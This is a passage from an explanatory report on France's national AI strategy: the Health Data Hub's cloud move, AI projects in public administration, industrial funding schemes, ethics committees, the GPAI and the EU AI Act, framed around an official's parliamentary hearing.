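The tender does not seem to have led to the final choice. In early February 2026, three ministers had to decide whether to take the platform off Microsoft's cloud in a single step. *Are We Ready?* (Guardans, 2026) is a teaching case about that decision. On 23 April, the Plateforme des données de santé announced that it had chosen Scaleway, a French provider, after a two-and-a-half-month selection process. It used an existing catalogue of cloud services for public bodies, and its announcement does not mention the 2025 tender. The government had probably decided to move the whole platform instead of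 making a separate arrangement for the copy.

No candidate met all of the more than 350 technical requirements, and Scaleway and the platform still had to build some security features together. Mobile Europe's *Scaleway to replace Microsoft in hosting French Health Data Hub* suggests that the technical criteria mattered more than already holding SecNumCloud, the French state's demanding security certification for clouds. Missing features had been a reason to reject OVH in 2019. Seven years later the gap was smaller, and the state was willing to help a French company close it, which resembles the industrial policy Pailhès had described.

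The platform expects to manage its own copy of the main database between the end of 2026 and early 2027, about four years after the government's original deadline. Its role may be narrower by then. Hospitals have been building their own data warehouses with 75 million euros of public money. *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* (Boero, 2026) reports that the Court acknowledged progress there in late November 2026 but regretted that the work on sovereignty was incomplete. According to the headline of Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Plateforme des données de santé*, the auditors have also endorsed ending the single entry point, which for the university hospitals' warehouses would mean giving up the Hub's original purpose.

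### Many projects and no plan

The rest of the strand aimed to get the administration itself to use AI. Macron had asked for flagship projects rather than a large plan imposed from above. Departments could apply for money through calls for AI projects and a general fund for public sector reform. They could also go to the Lab IA, a state team that helped them try out AI and put them in touch with researchers, notably at Inria.

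Pailhès told OPECST that no single document brought these actions together, partly because they were so decentralised. The armed forces had a roadmap and the economy ministry had a published plan, but the administration had neither.

He also said that the projects had gone beyond what the government had planned, and the state eventually committed about a third more than the 154 million euros programmed. Departments evidently wanted to use AI, and some had started well before the strategy. The Court counted 35 AI programmes at the economy and finance ministry since 2015, for example to detect tax fraud or answer users faster.

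The call supported 46 projects, at an average of about 1.7 million euros each. One aimed to recognise car models better so that fewer drivers would receive traffic fines by mistake. Others tried to spot companies heading for financial trouble, remove names from court decisions before publication, and detect fake online reviews. The Lab IA helped with 25 projects, developed shared tools and ran a network for the state's data scientists.

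The Court found the projects in the call interesting but isolated, with very little effect on how the administration as a whole worked. Several products, including some from the Lab IA, had proved useful in trials but then struggled to spread nationally or to other ministries. This is roughly what one would expect from how the government set up the funding. A department with a problem could get money to solve it, but it had little reason to design a tool for others, and no common plan made anyone responsible for spreading the successful ones. Macron's preference for projects probably got more of them started, but it also meant that most stayed where they began.

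Pailhès's slides for the hearing also include a promise that the state would by default publish the algorithms it used, so a department would need a reason to keep one secret. He did not discuss this aim or report any progress on it. It is harder to achieve with machine learning than with a tax formula, because a trained model's behaviour depends on data that the state often cannot release. Departments also have a reason not to disclose exactly how they look for fraud, since people could use that information to avoid detection.

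### After the money stopped

Public administration was no longer a priority in the strategy's second phase. From 2023 the state spent none of the strategy's money on it, and DINUM (formerly DINSIC) looked for cheap tools that several departments could share.

The most widely used is Albert API, which lets departments use open-source AI models to summarise, sort, search or transcribe. By the Court's audit of November 2025, more than 200 public digital products used it, making 10,000 requests a day in total, or only about fifty per product. The auditors found little objective evidence of its effect. An earlier experiment with a chatbot for staff at the local offices that help people with public services had gone badly because the answers were not good enough and staff could not trace their sources. DINUM had more success with Compar:IA, a public site for comparing chatbots in French, which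 had over a thousand visits a day.

The auditors thought DINUM had built too much itself and bought too little. French software companies might have had better products, and government orders would have helped them grow. The state began to examine products on the market in 2025. Overall, the Court described the results as very disappointing and the administration as behind. It named public administration and access to data, including sovereign storage, among five neglected subjects that it wanted at the centre of the strategy's third phase.

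## Industry, ethics and international cooperation

Pailhès told OPECST that the strategy had two main aims. The first was to keep in France the value that AI creates. He saw AI as a new stage of the digital revolution, which shifts profits from established companies towards new ones. The second aim was to develop an ethical European model. He said that the political influences on AI came mainly from Asia and the commercial ones mainly from North America, so Europe had to assert its own approach.

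He called two further aims less central but still important. France should not endanger its sovereignty by relying on foreign technology for strategic uses, and AI should improve people's living and working conditions. He admitted that the second aim still needed work and told the parliamentarians very little about it. His DINSIC slides for businesses address the fear of job losses by comparing Germany and France. Germany had 176,000 industrial robots in 2014 and France 32,000, while in 2019 Germany had 8 million industrial jobs and France 3.2 million. These figures show that a country can have many robots and many factory jobs, but they do not show that robots protected jobs, because Germany also has a much larger industrial sector.

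### The plan of July 2019

Pailhès said that France had no world leaders in technology but did have them in retail, energy, banking and insurance. He expected these companies to create a great deal of value by using AI in their own work. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, had counted 552 French AI start-ups, which had raised 2.1 billion euros. A newer count put the number of start-ups at 650.

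The economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, and Cédric O presented the economic part of the strategy in July 2019. The ministry's press kit, *L’intelligence artificielle au service des entreprises*, names three obstacles: companies selling AI had trouble convincing investors, potential customers did not know what was on offer and doubted that it would pay, and developers lacked data. Amiral Technologies, a supplier quoted in the kit, said manufacturers were reluctant to hand over their data or to use neural networks whose decisions nobody could fully explain.

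The ministers wanted to build up French suppliers, spread AI to all companies and get businesses to share data. They announced 100 million euros for three "grand challenges" (Grands défis), 5 million for a smaller scheme called Challenges IA, and 250 million from a general investment programme for large AI projects. In September 2018, the economy ministry had asked companies for ideas on sharing data and received 75 replies. It was about to offer funding to groups that would pool their data, provided they could manage without state aid within three years.

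Pailhès explained that the plan concentrated on algorithms and components for industrial systems, and on software and integration. It did not prioritize graphics chips or large general-purpose platforms like those of the American cloud companies. This was a reasonable way to spend limited money in a country with strong manufacturers, but it left France badly placed when ChatGPT appeared. According to the Court of Accounts, France's dependence on foreign technology for large language models then looked almost complete, and only one French company was working on such models at the start of 2023. About ten others soon followed, after the government changed its second-phase plans to support them.

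### What the Grands défis produced

The government's Innovation Council chose the first two Grands défis in July 2018. Each was supposed to address a socially important problem that was technically hard but might lead to products, and each had a director recruited for the job. Pailhès gave their budget as about 30 million euros. He probably meant 30 million each, which would roughly match the ministry's figure of 100 million for three challenges.

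The first challenge aimed to improve medical diagnosis with AI. Its director, Olivier Clatz, wanted to get diagnostic tools into use faster, make algorithms easier to test, and organise medical data better. The challenge funded 17 projects, and the Court calls the results mixed. The federation of medical specialties ran the largest project but carried out very little of it, and several others were still open in June 2025.

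The second challenge was to make AI systems secure and reliable, and to certify them. Its director, Julien Chiaroni, pointed out that a mistake by a film recommendation system matters little, whereas the maker of a self-driving car has to offer guarantees. Many industrial companies saw the lack of such guarantees as one of the main obstacles to using AI in their products.

This challenge produced more. Its main programme, Confiance.ai, put over a hundred software components for trustworthy AI online, some more mature than others, and published a white paper in October 2022. A second programme, Prissma, worked on the safety of autonomous transport. The French standards body, Afnor, also used the challenge to bring companies into the European and international committees that write AI standards. The standards work may matter most in the long run, because companies that help write a standard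 have some influence over what they will later have to prove.

In 2019 the government added a third challenge, which was to automate cybersecurity. Its organisers wanted to use machine learning to find weaknesses during a system's design and to detect and respond to attacks later. In July 2019 the state was still looking for a director. The Court's account of the first phase covers only the first two challenges.

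Both lost momentum when their coordinators left, and the tracking of money and results also suffered. Much the same happened to the indicators for the strategy as a whole. Hiring one energetic person to run a programme can work well, but the ministries needed a successor ready to take over.

### Spreading AI through the economy

Even after the July plan, Pailhès saw no major instrument for spreading AI through the economy. Challenges IA was a small-scale attempt to do this. A company or public body (the "sponsor") presented a problem and provided data, and start-ups competed to solve the problem. The defence and transport company Thales, for example, wanted a camera that could spot damage to the arms that carry current from overhead wires to trains. The national frequencies agency wanted to predict which radio sites it should inspect first.

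The state ran about a dozen of these challenges, sponsored by ten companies and seven public bodies. An evaluation by the DGE found that sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten, which would mean one or two of the seventeen. According to the Court, the organisers had not rigorously tested whether the solutions were robust enough for their intended use. This was an odd omission, since the strategy was also funding research on how to certify AI. A railway operator, for example, needs to know how often a system will miss a damaged part, which a convincing prototype built on sample data may not show.

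Most of the economy strand's shortfall (114 million euros committed out of 390 million) probably comes from the 250 million planned for large projects. The Grands défis and Challenges IA, the only two schemes listed under the economy in the Court's budget table, were supposed to cost 105 million together, close to the amount the auditors found. Some of the other money may still have gone to AI. Bpifrance has supported more than 600 industrial projects with an AI component since 2020, but through general schemes. The Court counted only what it could connect to the strategy, so French industry may have received more than 114 million euros for AI even though the plan itself fell short.

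Private companies eventually did more than was announced in 2019. Eight industrial groups, including Thales, Renault and Total, signed a manifesto at the July event and agreed to draw up joint actions by the end of the year. Pailhès presented the manifesto to the parliamentarians as a sign that French companies could offer researchers an alternative to American laboratories. The group later grew to sixteen companies, supported about ten research and teaching chairs, and funded more than a hundred doctoral theses.

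The Court also credits the successive coordinators, along with Bpifrance and Inria, with building a community of researchers, companies and investors. Many of those involved considered it one of the strategy's most valuable results. The community grew much faster in the second phase, so Pailhès can claim little more than a share of the credit for starting it.

The gap Pailhès had described remained after he left. The central aim of the strategy's second phase was to spread AI through the economy, but the government set aside only 10 million euros, about 1% of that phase's budget, to help companies adopt it. The auditors concluded that adoption had not accelerated as hoped.

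### Training and the environment

The assessment of continuing training examined one northern region, Hauts-de-France, in detail. Pailhès's idea of retraining science graduates was not yet part of a complete plan, and many bodies were involved. His successor, Renaud Vedel, took up the idea in June 2020. ActuIA (2020) reported his estimate that France would need 7,500 more data scientists within four years, as well as a broader effort to help people whose jobs would change. Five years later the Court found that France had still not caught up on training. This directly affected the fourth aim, because workers are unlikely to gain much from AI that their employers have not taught them to use.

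The environment was the weakest of the four priority sectors. Health had the data platform, defence had its own budget, and transport had a national strategy for autonomous vehicles under Anne-Marie Idrac. When Villani asked why he had heard nothing about the environment, Pailhès said it was at the same stage of diagnosis. The state was using AI to measure how much land was being built over, and some researchers in the 3IA institutes would work on environmental subjects. The environment ministry had not presented its data strategy, which was supposed to cover the use of AI for environmental monitoring and the energy AI consumes.

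By June 2020 the ministry was setting up an "ecolab", which would first assemble datasets and try out uses in areas such as transport. The best-documented result on energy came from the Jean Zay supercomputer, which uses 19 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. About 4 of these are recovered as waste heat, which warms the equivalent of 1,000 homes on the Saclay plateau. The engineering is good, but the project belonged to the research strand and does not make up for the responsible ministry's lack of a plan.

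### An "Airbus of AI"

France and Germany had already planned an "Airbus of batteries", a joint industrial project named after the European aircraft maker. The German economy minister, Peter Altmaier, wanted the same for AI. Villani thought the idea was more than a slogan, though not perfectly clear, and asked what progress had been made.

Pailhès answered that it had no definition and could mean a company, a joint project, or a proposal that the two countries would take to the European Union for funding. Le Maire had asked French cloud providers, including OVH and Outscale, to work out with German companies what it might be. But Germany gave varying signals about how far the idea had progressed, and Pailhès did not want to restart the kind of initiative that had fallen short before. He thought the European project for an exascale supercomputer, capable of a billion billion calculations a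 second, was a closer equivalent to the battery plan, because governments were making a joint industrial investment in a project they could define.

His caution seems right. Governments could divide up the work of building an Airbus aircraft, but nobody had said what an Airbus of AI would sell. The closest result may be Gaia-X, a Franco-German project to make European data and cloud services work together, which Vedel listed among France's achievements in 2020. Research cooperation went further. The two countries launched joint calls for projects, and in January 2020 Inria signed a framework agreement with the German research centre for AI.

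### A climate panel for AI

No ministry was responsible for ethics, so Pailhès worked on it himself. He described the work as having international, national and European levels, with the international level taking up most of his time. France and Canada had been working since 2018 on the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), and had reached an agreement at the G7 summit in Biarritz in 2019. Pailhès called the partnership an "IPCC of artificial intelligence", after the UN panel that assesses climate science for governments. It would provide independent expertise from around the world to inform democratic debate and the direction of the technology.

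The next step was the Global Forum on AI for Humanity in Paris, from 28 to 30 October 2019. Pailhès expected 300 leading scientists to discuss jobs and public acceptance as well as technical questions such as robustness, and to help set a programme of work for 2020. CNRS Le Journal's *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable*, an article published for the event, called for public debate on large-scale uses of AI and applying the precautionary principle where necessary.

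Fourteen countries and the European Union founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) on 15 June 2020 (OECD, 2026). Its experts worked on trustworthy AI, employment, data governance, and innovation. In July 2024 the GPAI merged its work with that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that had adopted its own AI principles in 2019. The new partnership had 44 members (OECD, 2024). Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, when the GPAI described shared values as the basis for admitting more countries (GPAI, 2026).

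The comparison between the GPAI and the climate panel was always too generous, because almost every country belongs to the panel, while China is not a member of the GPAI. The OECD hosts the partnership's secretariat, and government ministers help set its direction alongside business, trade unions and expert centres in France, Canada and Japan. Pailhès wanted both global expertise and a distinctively European ethics, which are hard to combine in one body. Countries with similar values can agree on principles more easily, but their findings will carry less weight with countries outside the group. Still, the GPAI has lasted, and France's early work on it gave the country a permanent place in the discussion.

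### Who should decide the ethics

Pailhès was preparing a pilot ethics committee within the CCNE, France's national advisory committee on bioethics. The pilot committee would work for eighteen months on autonomous vehicles, medical diagnosis and conversational agents, and the government would then decide what form a permanent committee should take.

Pailhès illustrated the difficulty with two seminars he had attended that Monday. One was with car manufacturers, on whether the public would accept autonomous vehicles, and the other was at the national health authority, on medical devices. The people at the two meetings were completely different. AI scientists were central to both subjects, but he said they could not be the ones to prescribe the ethics. He did not develop the argument, but the example suggests he meant that a computer scientist can explain how often a diagnostic system makes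 mistakes, while the doctors and patients who have to live with those mistakes have a better claim to decide how many are acceptable.

The pilot lasted much longer than eighteen months. Its members, writing as the CNPEN, recalled that the prime minister had asked them to prepare for a permanent committee, and that from the spring of 2020 they had to produce urgent opinions on questions that had seemed distant. The CCNE's *Rapport d'activité* includes a joint opinion, dated November 2022, on AI in medical diagnosis, one of Pailhès's three subjects.

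The prime minister created the permanent committee by decree in May 2024 (CCNE du Numérique, *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique*, 2024). Its twenty members were not appointed until September 2025, six years after the hearing. They include many scientists, but also judges, lawyers, a sociologist and a historian of religions (CCNEN, *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination*, 2025). This fits Pailhès's view that scientists should take part without deciding alone. The armed forces ministry had set up its own ethics committee earlier, in January 2020, and that committee gave an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons the following year.

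### Trust through rules

Work was furthest advanced at the European level. An expert group appointed by the European Commission had written ethical guidelines and policy recommendations. France Diplomatie's *Transparency and accountability* lists the group's seven criteria: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president-elect, had promised a law on AI within her first hundred days. Pailhès noted that such a law had not been on the Commission's agenda before.

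Pailhès supported regulation because he thought that if governments made and enforced rules, people would feel that their data were protected and share them more readily, whereas the market alone would feed distrust. He presented this as the reasoning behind the GDPR, the European data protection law. But he immediately acknowledged that people who say they worry about privacy still give away their data for free services.

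This weakens the argument as it applies to search engines and social networks, which evidently get plenty of data without much trust. The argument works better for hospital records or a manufacturer's production data, because the owners can refuse to share them. AI developers in France needed these kinds of data, and the Health Data Hub's later troubles support him on this point.

Pailhès also accepted that the new law would have to promote a European standard without harming European companies. At the end of the hearing, Villani put the opposing case more strongly, citing the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee, who was touring the world saying that China would win and that rules and hesitation would paralyse Europe. Pailhès hoped that ethics would set Europe apart commercially, but he acknowledged that China had recently adopted ethical principles too, so principles alone would not be much of an advantage.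 The certification challenge was a more convincing answer, because proof that a system is safe helps its manufacturer sell it.

The law took far longer than a hundred days. The Commission first published a White Paper calling for an "ecosystem of trust", and the EU adopted its AI Act only in June 2024. France had by then prepared for part of the work. In ActuIA's *After ChatGPT SNIA review as of December 7 2024*, the coordinator Guillaume Avrin said that France had won in all five European tenders for AI testing facilities and was leading the only project to prepare centres for checking compliance with the Act. He was assessing his own strategy, but the results he cited are specific and in the field that the 2018 challenge had opened.

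### The risks he discussed

Pailhès talked about risk mostly in terms of what France might lose. It could become dependent on foreign technology, and on this point he quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever masters AI will control the world. People could lose trust and stop sharing data, and researchers could leave for better-paid jobs abroad. AI could also disappoint people and go out of fashion again.

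At the hearing, neither Pailhès nor the parliamentarians mentioned the possibility of AI systems escaping human control, although the European experts' criteria included human oversight and the certification challenge dealt with the reliability of autonomous systems. This does not show that he dismissed the risk, because the parliamentarians had invited him to report on the progress of a government programme that had no measure on the subject. By December 2024, according to Avrin, France was the only EU member state in the AI Safety Network, which brings together government bodies that study the risks of advanced AI.
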